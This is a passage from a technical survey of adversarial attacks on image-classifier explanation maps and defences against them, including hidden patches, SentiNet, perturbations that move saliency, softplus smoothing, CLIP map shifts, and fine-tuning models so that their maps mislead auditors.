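A patch can also make a network choose the target class by lowering the scores of other classes. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a black grouse a score of 14 for "black grouse" and 11 for "partridge". If a patch lowers the first score to 9, the network's answer changes to "partridge", whose score is still 11. That score comes from the bird, so a Grad-CAM map for "partridge" would correctly not highlight the patch.

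The loss used to optimise the patch allows for this. If $y_k$ is the score for class $k$ and $t$ is the target, the first term of the loss is

$$-\log p_t = \log \sum_k e^{\,y_k - y_t}.$$

Only the differences between class scores affect the prediction, so lowering every other class's score by 5 has the same effect as raising the target's by 5. The penalty on the map then favours lowering the other classes' scores, because this adds no heat to the map for the target class.

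An untargeted patch may need to lower only one or two class scores. A randomly chosen target usually starts behind many other classes, but lowering their scores could still help. If the target starts at 2 and its strongest rival at 14, the patch could raise the target to 15, or raise it to 9 and push all the rivals below 8. The second patch adds 7 points to the target's score instead of 13, so the map has less of an increase to show. Comparing the scores before and after the attack would show how much each patch relied on lowering rivals' scores, but Subramanya and colleagues reported only success rates and energy ratios.

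### What the ResNet-34 result rules out

ResNet-34 makes it possible to separate averaging from the other explanations. After its last convolutional layer, it averages each channel over all $Z$ positions and passes the averages to one fully connected layer. If $w_k^c$ is that layer's weight for channel $k$ and class $c$, and $b^c$ is a constant, the score is

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w_k^c\, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}.$$

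The gradient for channel $k$ is $w_k^c / Z$ at every position, so averaging loses nothing and opposite gradients cannot cancel as they do in the two-position example. Draelos and Carin prove that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps at the last convolutional layer of such networks, which include ResNets and DenseNets. To measure a difference between the methods in their experiments, they had to use modified versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without this pooling.

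Subramanya and colleagues hid patches from Grad-CAM on the standard versions of both networks. If they took the maps from the last convolutional layer, as is usual, Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients cannot explain either result, and HiResCAM would have missed the patches too.

Distant units are the most likely explanation for ResNet-34. The same calculation as for VGG19 gives a receptive field 899 pixels wide at its last convolution, so all 49 positions in its 7 × 7 grid depend on the entire image. Lowering rival scores may also have helped. On VGG19 all three mechanisms are possible, and the published results do not show how much each contributed. Comparing activations far from the patch location, with and without the patch, would be one way to find out.

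### Looking for the patch in the map

Several defences use an attribution map to find a patch, which works only if the patch appears in the map. In 2018, Jamie Hayes proposed one based on the removal of digital watermarks. It looks for a dense cluster in a saliency map and fills in that part of the image from its surroundings. Hayes also described attacks that evade such defences, and in 2020 Chiang and colleagues broke both Hayes's defence and the gradient-smoothing filter LGS.

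*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) added a second check, because an ordinary photograph also has bright regions in its Grad-CAM map. SentiNet computes the map for the predicted class and keeps every area with at least 15% of the maximum heat. It also computes maps for other classes that may be present and subtracts the areas they share with the first map. It then pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean photographs and counts how many the network assigns to the originally predicted class.

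A large region could change many answers just by covering the objects in those photographs. SentiNet therefore also pastes random noise in the same shape and records the network's confidence. A small adversarial patch changes most answers, while noise of the same size has little effect. SentiNet learns the normal range of these two measurements from clean images, so it needs no examples of attacks.

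Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on VGG16 with the "toaster" patch by Brown and colleagues, enlarged to about a quarter of the image. The patch fooled the network on 338 of 400 images, and SentiNet caught 333 of these. It also raised a false alarm on 4.8% of clean images. In a video of a banana beside a printed patch, it detected the patch in 93.7% of frames and raised false alarms in 9.8% of the frames without a patch. Each image took about 2.5 seconds, which they considered too slow for driving.

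The researchers also tested attackers who knew about SentiNet. One attack optimised patches to change the classification and reduce the Grad-CAM heat at the same time, much like the later attack by Subramanya and colleagues. They tried several weightings of the two goals, making 40 patches for each weighting and pasting each patch into 100 images. Even at the best weighting, only about 10% of attempts achieved both. They concluded that a patch can hardly avoid showing up on the Grad-CAM map without becoming less effective.

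The 2019 results contradict this conclusion, since Subramanya and colleagues achieved both goals on most images, even with universal patches. Their task was easier in some ways, because the patches stayed in one corner and the universal ones involved only 20 classes. But the low success rate in the SentiNet tests is probably due more to that particular attack than to Grad-CAM.

Chou and colleagues also tried to move the heat from a patch in the top left corner to the bottom right. When this failed, they concluded that a local pattern can affect only the nearby part of the map. But the uniform-map patch from 2019 was in the top left corner and added heat to the top right.

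Subramanya and colleagues did not run SentiNet on their patches, but its design suggests that if a patch is dark in the map, SentiNet would cut out a harmless part of the photograph and test that instead. If the map is nearly uniform, it would cut out most of the image, which would change answers mainly by covering other objects, as noise would. Most of the hidden patches also worked on only one image, so they might pass the second check even if SentiNet found them. Chou and colleagues list such single-image patches as an open problem.

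### A bright spot with a different cause

Object detectors present a different problem because the attacker often wants an object to disappear. *We Can Always Catch You* (Liang, Li and Huang, 2021) studied patches that hide a person from YOLO, a widely used detector. For each box it draws, YOLO estimates the probability that the box contains any object, called the object confidence, and the probability of each class. The patches lower the object confidence.

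To their surprise, the patch was usually the brightest part of the Grad-CAM map for "person". They therefore painted the brightest 15% of pixels grey and ran YOLO again. YOLO missed the person in all 50 attacked images without this filter. With it, YOLO found the person in 46 of those images and in all 50 clean ones. The filter took about 85 milliseconds per image.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the patch creates phantom people that confuse the detector, but did not test this. Whatever the reason, the map explains the "person" probability, while the attack works by lowering the object confidence. The bright spot is therefore a side effect that an attacker does not need to preserve.

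The researchers then tested how easily an attacker could remove this side effect. They adjusted the patches to lower their total Grad-CAM score by about 70%, mostly changing pixels where this did not raise the object confidence. They also simulated the blur and darkening caused by printing. Of the 50 adjusted patches, 28 got past the filter, compared with 4 before the adjustment. The researchers expected further tuning to get more patches past it.

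Their second detector starts with the small block of the image that looks most like part of a person, then gradually enlarges the region and runs YOLO at each step. It uses no attribution map. In a normal photograph, a person who is recognisable from a small part should still be recognisable when more is visible. If YOLO finds a person and then loses them as the region grows, the detector raises an alarm.

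This method caught 48 of the 50 original patches and 47 of the 50 adjusted ones, with no false alarms on 100 clean images. It also flagged all 20 test images of people in adversarial T-shirts, which came from another research group. It takes about 1.5 seconds per image. The method changes YOLO's input and checks the output, so hiding a patch from Grad-CAM does not help an attacker. But the adjusted patches were designed to evade the first detector, so the results don't show how well this method would withstand an attack designed for it.

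### Adding the map to the image

*Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses Grad-CAM to detect perturbations spread over the whole image. The method blends the map into the image and classifies the result. The map should emphasise whatever supports the original answer, so if the answer changes, the method flags the image as adversarial. To disturb the finely tuned perturbation, a second version also swaps the red and blue channels, and a third subtracts the average brightness of the training images.

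The results suggest that the map contributes little. The table shows the percentage of attacks detected on VGG16 and the percentage of clean images that kept their original label. FGSM is the fast gradient sign method, and C&W is a slower attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for a very small perturbation.

| Method | FGSM detected | C&W detected | Clean labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% map | 18.4 | 30.4 | 94.8 |
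| Colour swap | 70.7 | 53.6 | 94.8 |
| Colour swap and 10% map | 69.5 | 47.8 | 94.3 |
| Brightness | 82.8 | 63.8 | 93.7 |
| Brightness and 10% map | 82.8 | 69.6 | 93.7 |

Adding the map to the colour swap makes detection slightly worse, and adding it to the brightness change helps only against C&W. A stronger map helps more but changes the labels of many clean images. At 50%, the map alone detects 68.4% of FGSM attacks, but only 69.5% of clean images keep their label.

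Ye and colleagues did not test patches or an attacker who knew about the defence. They acknowledge that such an attacker could get around the colour swap by optimising the perturbation for swapped colours. Even an ordinary patch might pass the map test, because a map that highlights the patch emphasises the area that supports the wrong answer.

### Raindrops on the lens

An attack that removes evidence from an image may leave no bright region in the Grad-CAM heatmap. *AdvRain* (Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique, 2023) describes a transparent sticker for a camera lens that imitates raindrops, each of which blurs a small part of the image. The attacker runs Grad-CAM to find the areas that most influence the classifier, tries random positions for the drops within them, and keeps the positions that cause the most errors. The attacker uses one set of drops for all images of a class.

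The researchers simulated the drops digitally. With drops 10 pixels in radius, VGG19's accuracy fell from 100% on the clean test images to 72% with 10 drops, 59% with 20 and 39% with 40. Twenty drops with a radius of 15 pixels reduced it to 37%, but could cover about 28% of the image. The paper's abstract reports a fall in accuracy of more than 45% for 20 drops, but the main table gives 41 percentage points.

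The drops' positions matter more than the blur alone. In one comparison, randomly placed drops left accuracy at 97%, while drops in optimised positions reduced it to 40%. In this attack, Grad-CAM shows the attacker which parts of the object to blur.

Guesmi and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps for AdvRain and for an ordinary patch. With the patch, the highlighted area shifted from the object towards the patch. With AdvRain, the map still covered parts of the object but left out some important features, and no compact bright spot appeared. This result is consistent with Grad-CAM working correctly, because a blurred area contains little evidence for the wrong class and a faithful map for that class would not highlight it. The error comes from the missing detail, which a map of positive evidence cannot show.

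The comparison consists of example images, and the researchers ran no patch detector. SentiNet would probably struggle to detect the drops, because a blurred drop pasted onto another photograph covers a little of the image but doesn't push the classifier towards a particular class. SentiNet found both patches in 97.4% of images that contained two, but those patches were bright in the map. Guesmi and colleagues suggest defending against AdvRain with a network that removes the drops before classification, or by training the classifier on images with simulated rain, but they tested neither.

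## Perturbations that change the map and keep the prediction

The hidden patches changed a classifier's answer and kept the map from revealing the cause. An attacker can also change the map without changing the answer. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017 preprint, published at a conference in 2019) gives a medical example. A network correctly classifies a pathology image as malignant, and a doctor uses the attribution map to decide where to take a biopsy. A faint perturbation that makes the map highlight a different region could lead the doctor to biopsy the wrong place, and someone checking only the network's answers would not notice.

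### Moving the heat

Let $I(x)$ be the attribution map for image $x$, scaled so that its values add up to 1, and let $D$ measure how much two maps differ. The attack looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_\delta\ D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

with the added condition that the predicted label stays the same. The limit $\epsilon$ applies to each colour value separately.

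Ghorbani and colleagues used three versions of $D$. The top-k attack lowers the share of saliency on the $k$ pixels that were most important in the original map. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as it can. The targeted attack raises the share of saliency inside a region the attacker chooses. Each attack takes 300 small steps and keeps the image with the largest $D$ among those that still get the original label.

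The tests used 512 ImageNet photographs, a small classifier called SqueezeNet, and three explanation methods. The first method was the input gradient. The second, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the actual image and multiplies that average by the difference between the two images. The third, DeepLIFT, passes relevance back through the network by comparing its activations with those for a reference image. The attacks changed none of the predicted labels and barely changed the network's confidence. In one targeted attack, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the maps highlighted a cloud above it.

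Random noise reordered the most important pixels but didn't change the overall shape of the maps much. Moving each colour value up or down by 8 at random left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000 on average, mostly because pixels with similar importance swapped ranks. The shift in a map's centre of mass best matched the change people perceive, and the mass-centre attack caused a far larger shift than noise did. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

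The researchers also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by estimating which training images affected it most. They used a classifier that distinguishes roses from sunflowers. On average, a perturbation of size 8 left only two of the original five most influential training images in the top five. In one example, the explanation for a sunflower image changed from pictures of sunflowers to pictures of roses, while the network's confidence in the sunflower label increased.

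### A map of the attacker's choice

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made the map match any picture they chose. If $h(x)$ is the map, $h^t$ the target map and $g(x)$ the network's output, their attack minimises

$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2.$$

The first term pulls the map towards the target. The second keeps the whole output close to its original value, which is stricter than keeping only the label. $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms.

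"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" reports attacks on VGG-16, using 100 images for each of six explanation methods: input gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes relevance backwards by fixed rules, and pattern attribution, which does so by learned rules. Grad-CAM was not tested. The target was the map of another randomly chosen photograph, so the explanation for a dog could take the shape of a cat. In a separate demonstration, the map displayed a sentence saying it had been manipulated.

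All the images kept their labels, and the vector of class probabilities typically changed by about 0.001, so someone monitoring the network's confidence as well as its answers would see nothing wrong. The attack worked about as well on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121.

Most image classifiers use ReLU, a function that passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero. Its slope is constant on either side of zero, so its second derivative there is zero. The optimisation needs that second derivative to calculate how a change in the image affects a map made from gradients. Both groups therefore replaced ReLU with a smooth function during the attack, then tested the finished image on the original network.

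### Why the gradient can turn

A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient by approximately $H\delta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the class score. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrated this with a single unit, $S = q(w^\top x)$. As in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in $w^\top x$.

Perturbing the input to the single unit cannot shift saliency from one part of the map to another, because the gradient is $q'(w^\top x)\,w$ and the perturbation multiplies every entry by the same factor. Scaling the map to sum to 1 removes that factor. For the pattern to change, the network needs at least two units whose gradients point in different directions.

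Dombrowski and colleagues explain geometrically how a perturbation can change the saliency map without changing the output. The images for which the network gives the winning class the same score $c$ form a surface, much as all the points at one altitude form a contour line on a hill. The gradient is always at right angles to this surface, because it points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. If the surface bends sharply, the gradient turns with it, and a short step along the surface around the bend produces a very different map with exactly the same output.

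Two pixels are enough to see this. Let their brightnesses be $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let the network output the larger one:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2).$$

| Image | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.99) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (0.99, 1.00) | 1 | (0, 1) |

Each pixel changes by 0.01, or about 2.5 of the 255 brightness levels. The output stays at exactly 1, but the gradient turns by 90°, so all the heat in the saliency map moves from the first pixel to the second. The contour for an output of 1 has a right-angled corner at (1, 1), and the two images lie on either side of it. The corner comes from the ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. A real classifier has a huge number of ReLUs, and an attacker can search for corners in about 150,000 dimensions instead of two.

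Softplus is the smooth substitute for ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big).$$

Softplus is almost identical to ReLU when $\beta$ is large, and a small $\beta$ rounds off the corner. In the two-pixel network, the gradient becomes $(s,\ 1-s)$ with $s = 1/(1+e^{-\beta(x_1-x_2)})$. The two images still have equal outputs, but the angle between their gradients shrinks as $\beta$ decreases.

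| Activation | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Turn between the two images |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | 90° |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.731, 0.269) | 50° |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.525, 0.475) | 5.7° |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.502, 0.498) | 0.6° |

Dombrowski and colleagues proved a general limit of this kind. Let $n(p)$ be the gradient at $p$, scaled to length 1. For two nearby points on the same surface,

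$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the area, $d$ is the distance along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The limit holds because each small step along the surface turns the gradient by at most the curvature times the length of the step, and these turns add up. In the two-pixel network, the strongest curvature is $\beta/\sqrt2$ and the distance is about 0.014, so the limit is about $0.01\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the scaled gradient can change by at most about 0.01, compared with 1.41 for a right-angled turn. With $\beta = 100$, the limit is about 1 and the actual change is 0.84.

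The bound uses distance along the surface, which can be much greater than the straight-line distance between two images. If the surface folds back on itself, two nearly identical images can lie on opposite sides of the fold and have unrelated gradients.

ReLU corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, for which the theorem's bound allows any change. The theorem therefore explains how a map can change sharply, but it does not prove that every ReLU network has maps that do. It also assumes that the gradient's norm stays above some minimum in the region considered, and it covers only maps made from plain gradients.

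### Smoothing the explanation

The proposed remedy, which follows from the bound, is to keep the ReLU network for the prediction and compute the map from a copy with softplus units and a $\beta$ of around 1. This requires no retraining, and the map still takes only one forward and one backward pass.

When Dombrowski and colleagues applied this to attacked images, lowering $\beta$ restored the original map for all six explanation methods, including those the theorem doesn't cover. SmoothGrad, an older technique that averages the maps of noisy copies of an image, had a similar effect but typically needs 10 to 50 copies. The two methods are related because, for a one-layer network, the softplus gradient exactly equals the ReLU gradient averaged over a certain kind of random noise.

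An attacker who knows about the smoothing can optimise against the smoothed map. When the researchers tried this, smoothing made the attack harder but did not rule it out. The attacked maps resembled their targets less closely than in the attacks on unsmoothed maps, and the perturbations were as visible or slightly more so.

Using the softplus copy also makes the map less faithful, because the map is computed from a network that did not make the prediction. In the two-pixel example, the real network's gradient at the image (1, 0) is (1, 0), so a small change to the second pixel has no effect on its output. The softplus copy with $\beta = 1$ has a gradient of (0.73, 0.27) at the same image, so its map gives the second pixel more than a quarter of the total heat.

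The supplement by Dombrowski and colleagues reports that as $\beta$ falls, gradient maps become more like those of Guided Backpropagation and the relevance methods. Adebayo and colleagues had found that Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed when they randomised the network's weights. Anyone who relies on smoothed gradients should therefore run the same check, though the resemblance doesn't prove that these gradients would fail it.

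### Whether the new map is wrong

Ghorbani and colleagues themselves raised the objection that the perturbed image is a different image, so perhaps it should have a different map. A gradient map measures how sensitive the network is at one input, and it does so correctly both before and after the attack. In their view, the network is fragile, not the explanation method.

The two-pixel network supports them, since both gradients in the first table are correct. But a user who looks at the map usually wants to know what the output is based on, not how a tiny change would affect it. Blacking out the first pixel of the image (1.00, 0.99) only lowers the output from 1 to 0.99, because the second pixel then determines it. Either pixel alone is enough to keep the output near 1. A map that highlights only one of them therefore misleads the user about the evidence, even though it shows the output's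 sensitivity to tiny changes correctly.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argue in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* that an explanation is valid around a point only if it stays roughly constant nearby. A gradient map cannot always meet this condition and remain accurate. In the two-pixel network, any map that stays the same across the corner must be wrong about the local sensitivity on at least one side. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list adversarial manipulation among the common failures of these methods and conclude that an attribution means something only relative to the assumptions behind it. On that view, whether the attacked map is wrong depends on what its user was told it measures.

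The mass-centre and top-k attacks do little to answer the objection, since they perturb the whole image and may change the network's reasons for its answer as well as the map. The target maps of Dombrowski and colleagues are harder for a defender of the methods to explain, because one of them is a line of text, and it is hard to believe that the network's reasons take that form.

The recovery of the original map is even stronger evidence. If the attack had moved the region the network relies on, a smoothed map of the attacked image should highlight the new region. Instead, it highlighted the original one, which suggests that the perturbation changed only the fine local slopes. This argument requires some trust in the smoothed map. Hidden patches are a cleaner test of whether a map is wrong because their location is known. For attacks that keep the label, a direct check would be to cover the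 newly highlighted region in the attacked image and see whether the class score falls more than when the original region is covered.

### Attacks with less access

The attacks described so far need the network's weights. AttaXAI (2023) instead uses an evolution strategy, which tries random variations of a perturbation, scores each one and moves towards those that score well. It needs only the network's outputs and the attribution maps, but it takes many queries.

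*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) reduced the attack to one step. The attacker finds the class that the network ranks second for the original image, picks another picture that the network assigns to that class with high confidence, and computes that picture's attribution map. The attacker then blends the picture's colour values with the highest positive attributions faintly into the original image at the same positions. With a blending weight of 3%, a value of 200 in the original and 100 in the other picture becomes 197.

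The researchers measured the change in a map by summing the absolute differences and dividing by the original map's total. Two maps with equal totals and no overlap would score 200%. The researchers added random noise as a baseline. The table gives results for a blending weight of 3% with DeepLIFT SHAP, a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several reference images.

| Network | Share of positive features blended in | Map change, attack | Map change, noise |
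|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 40% | 59.9% | 48.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 10% | 71.9% | 31.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 40% | 105.8% | 52.1% |

Pesce and colleagues' claim that their method clearly beats noise holds for ViT-B/16, a transformer, but not for ResNet-18, a convolutional network. On ResNet-18, noise changes the map more than their method does when the attacker blends in few features, and nearly as much at 10%. Most of the effect on ResNet-18 is probably the sensitivity to random noise that Ghorbani and colleagues reported in 2017.

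The procedure does not force the label to stay the same, but the prediction is fairly stable at these settings. At 10%, the attack changed the network's confidence in its answer by about 1 percentage point on both networks. Stronger settings changed the confidence more. With a blending weight of 15% and 80% of the features, the map for ViT-B/16 changed by 188.8% and the confidence by about 13 points.

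The measure also doesn't show where the heat went. A map whose pixels flicker in place can score as high as one whose heat has moved to another object, though only the second would send a doctor to the wrong spot. The attack has no target region either. An outsider can use it to spoil a map without the network's weights, but Dombrowski and colleagues could do more with access to the weights. The outsider also needs maps for their own pictures, so a service that returns only labels would not be enough.

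### Explanation maps in CLIP

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) applied the idea to CLIP, a network that matches images with text. CLIP turns the whole image into one vector and each candidate label into another, then picks the label whose vector is most similar to the image's. It also produces a vector for each small tile of the image, and the explanation map shows how similar each tile's vector is to the vector for a text such as "bench".

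The label and the map therefore come from different outputs of the network. This probably makes the map easier to change on its own than a gradient map, which is computed directly from the score it is meant to explain.

The X-Shift attack chooses a misleading text, such as "ground", then raises the similarity between that text and the highest-scoring tiles and lowers it for the rest. Other terms in the loss preserve the original label and keep the map concentrated, and the attack may alter only a limited number of pixels. The method uses gradients, so the attacker needs the network or a close copy, although the paper describes the attack as needing no access to the network's parameters. A copy is easy to obtain because CLIP's weights are public.

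The table gives the range across three versions of CLIP. Overlap is the number of top tiles that appear in both the map before the attack and the map after it, divided by the number that appear in either. Lower overlap means a stronger attack.

| Dataset | Overlap of top tiles | Largest change in any probability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.450–0.551 | 0.000–0.004 |
| Flickr30k | 0.727–0.867 | 0.000 |
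| MS-COCO | 0.556–0.611 | 0.000 |

These are moderate shifts. If two maps each have 10 top tiles and share 7, their overlap is 7/13, or 0.54. So even on ImageNet, roughly six or seven of the ten most important tiles stay the same, and on Flickr30k more than eight do. These figures fall well short of showing that an attacker can manipulate explanations "arbitrarily".

The study's test of the separate loss terms is also puzzling. The overlap was 0.786 with the full loss, 0.818 with only the term that moves the map, and 0.724 with that term removed. The map therefore shifted most without the term meant to shift it. The text describes the opposite pattern, so the researchers may have mixed up the rows or misread the measure. It is unclear how much of the shift comes from the attack's main idea and how much from perturbing the image at all. The results include no comparison with random noise,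 which would help settle this.

Babadi and Karimipour compared X-Shift with ordinary attacks on the prediction. They let the ordinary attacks change each colour value by up to 128/255, and X-Shift by up to 4/255. On one example for each of two networks, all the ordinary attacks changed the map more than X-Shift did, but unlike X-Shift, they also changed the label.

This comparison weakens the evidence that predictions stay stable. The ordinary attacks changed the label, although the largest change in any probability was only 0.0014 to 0.0061. A change of 0.004, as on ImageNet, therefore doesn't show that the label stayed the same. The changes are probably this small because the researchers computed probabilities from the raw similarities, as the formula for their loss does. CLIP normally divides the similarities by a small number, the temperature, to spread them out. Without this step, all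 the probabilities are nearly equal and no attack can change them much. For example, two labels with similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 get probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, whereas with a temperature of 0.01 the first gets 0.99995.

The perturbations transferred to other versions of CLIP to some degree. Those made for ViT-B/32 gave an overlap of 0.63 on ViT-L/14, and those made for ViT-L/14 gave an overlap of 0.86 on ViT-B/32. Without a noise baseline, the second figure is weak evidence of transfer.

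### Stability, sparsity and faithfulness

Smoothing changes how the map is made, but one can also train the network so that its ordinary maps are better. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) distinguishes three properties of a good map, which are sparsity, stability and faithfulness. A map is sparse if a few pixels hold most of its value, stable if it changes little when the image changes little, and faithful if it shows which pixels the network relied on. A method that always highlighted the same small circle in the middle of the image would be perfectly stable and very sparse, but its maps would be worthless because they would not depend on what the network did.

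They trained each network in three ways: normally, adversarially (on attacked images), and adversarially with an extra block that blurs the feature maps after the first stage. The blur should remove abrupt local changes in the features, which would otherwise make the gradient erratic. The table shows the results for input gradients. FMNIST contains small pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 small photographs, and ImageNette ten classes from ImageNet.

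| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Sparsity (higher is sparser) | Output-side instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | Normal | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| FMNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| FMNIST | Adversarial, blurred | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, blurred | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
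| ImageNette | Normal | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial, blurred | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training makes the maps sparser on all three datasets, but less stable by the last measure. The blur recovers some of the lost stability, but the normally trained network still has the lowest instability on every dataset, for both plain and integrated gradients. Accuracy also falls by about 10 percentage points on the first two datasets and by 26 to 30 on ImageNette.

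The instability measure divides the change in the map by the change in the network's output, so it can rise even when the map becomes steadier. Suppose a small perturbation changes a normal network's map by 4 units and its output by 2, for a ratio of 2. If adversarial training reduces these changes to 3 and 1, the ratio rises to 3. This may be part of what happened, because Bhusal and colleagues also found that adversarial training made maps more stable when they added noise to the image. The blur improved that kind of stability further.

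That noise was random, however, and not optimised to change the map. The result is encouraging for ordinary use, but it leaves open how these networks would fare against the attacks of Ghorbani or Dombrowski and their colleagues. The paper's theory does not settle this, because it bounds the change in the gradient of a single unit, where a perturbation can change the gradient's length but not its direction.

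In one study, 65 participants rated the maps from the blurred networks as more sufficient and more trustworthy. These ratings are evidence about the maps' appearance rather than their faithfulness, since crowd workers in Draelos and Carin's study often preferred the less faithful of two maps. A test that removes the highlighted pixels and records the effect on the prediction gives better evidence of faithfulness, and the blurred networks did not do worse on it.

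Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, worked out where the sparsity comes from. If an attacker may shift each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, a linear score changes by up to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' sizes. Training against this attacker therefore puts a price on that sum. Suppose the image is (1, 0.5) and the score should be 1:

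| Weights | Score | Sum of sizes | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 1 | 1.2 | 0.89 |

Training favours the first set of weights because its sum is smaller, and the gradient map for that set has only one non-zero pixel. If the limit applied to the overall length of the perturbation instead, training would favour the second set, and the map would cover both pixels. This fits the experiments, in which training against length-limited attacks did not make the maps sparser by the researchers' main summary measure.

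Lunk and colleagues prove that, for two-layer networks, a close relative of adversarial training leads to an optimal classifier that balances a small average sum of gradient sizes against low complexity. The result holds in the limit of much data, many units and weak attacks, and the proof doesn't cover deep networks. In tests with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, adversarially trained networks had sparser gradients and smaller sums of gradient sizes, even when the training attacks were weak enough to leave accuracy almost unchanged.

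On this account, the map is sparse because the retrained network responds to fewer pixels. The sparse map can therefore be faithful to the retrained network, but not to the one it replaced. It isn't necessarily stable, and a shorter gradient may even turn more easily. Adding (0, 0.1) to a gradient of (1, 0) turns it by 6°, but adding it to (0.1, 0) turns it by 45°. Adversarial training protects a map only if it reduces the curvature more than it shortens the gradient.

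## Models altered to give misleading maps

Adversarial training changes a network's maps as a side effect, but anyone who controls the training can also change them on purpose. The maps then mislead even on images with no patch or perturbation. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, give the example of a developer who has to show regulators that an income-prediction model is fair. The developer finds that the model relies on race and sex but, instead of removing the bias, retrains the model so that its attribution map gives these features no weight. Accuracy barely changes, and the regulators have no original model to compare it with.

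### Fine-tuning with a penalty on the map

Heo and colleagues start from a trained network with weights $w_0$ and train it further to minimise

$$\mathcal L_C(w) + \lambda\,\mathcal L_F(w, w_0).$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which keeps the network accurate. The second is a penalty on its maps, with weight $\lambda$.

In passive fooling, the penalty makes the maps uninformative, and the researchers tried three versions. Location fooling pulls every map towards a fixed pattern, such as a frame around the edge of the image. Top-k fooling lowers the values of the pixels that ranked highest in the original map. Centre-mass fooling moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible from its original position. In active fooling, the penalty swaps the maps of two classes, so that in a picture containing both an elephant and a fire engine, the map for "African elephant" highlights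 the fire engine and the map for "fire engine" highlights the elephant.

They fine-tuned VGG19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on ImageNet, with the penalty on either Grad-CAM or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The table shows, for each method, the percentage of 10,000 validation images on which passive fooling succeeded.

| Fooling | Penalty on | VGG19: Grad-CAM | VGG19: LRP | ResNet-50: Grad-CAM | ResNet-50: LRP | DenseNet-121: Grad-CAM | DenseNet-121: LRP |
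|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 5.8 | 97.3 | 0.8 | 81.8 | 0.4 |
| Location | LRP | 0.8 | 87.5 | 42.1 | 83.2 | 35.7 | 26.6 |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 96.0 | 30.9 | 99.9 | 5.3 | 98.3 | 1.9 |
| Top-k | LRP | 31.5 | 96.3 | 46.3 | 61.5 | 62.3 | 53.8 |
| Centre-mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 0.8 | 72.7 | 21.8 |
| Centre-mass | LRP | 49.9 | 99.9 | 66.4 | 63.3 | 66.8 | 51.9 |

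The percentages depend on thresholds the researchers chose for each type of fooling. Centre-mass fooling counts as successful if the map's centre shifts by a tenth of the image's diagonal, which would not always lead a viewer to look at the wrong object.

A penalty on Grad-CAM fools Grad-CAM on at least two images in three but usually leaves LRP intact. A penalty on LRP often fools Grad-CAM as well, and on DenseNet-121 it fools Grad-CAM more often than it fools LRP. Heo and colleagues attribute the transfer to the methods' shared use of gradients but do not explain the asymmetry. An auditor who compared several methods would catch many of these networks, unless the supplier had penalised all those methods together.

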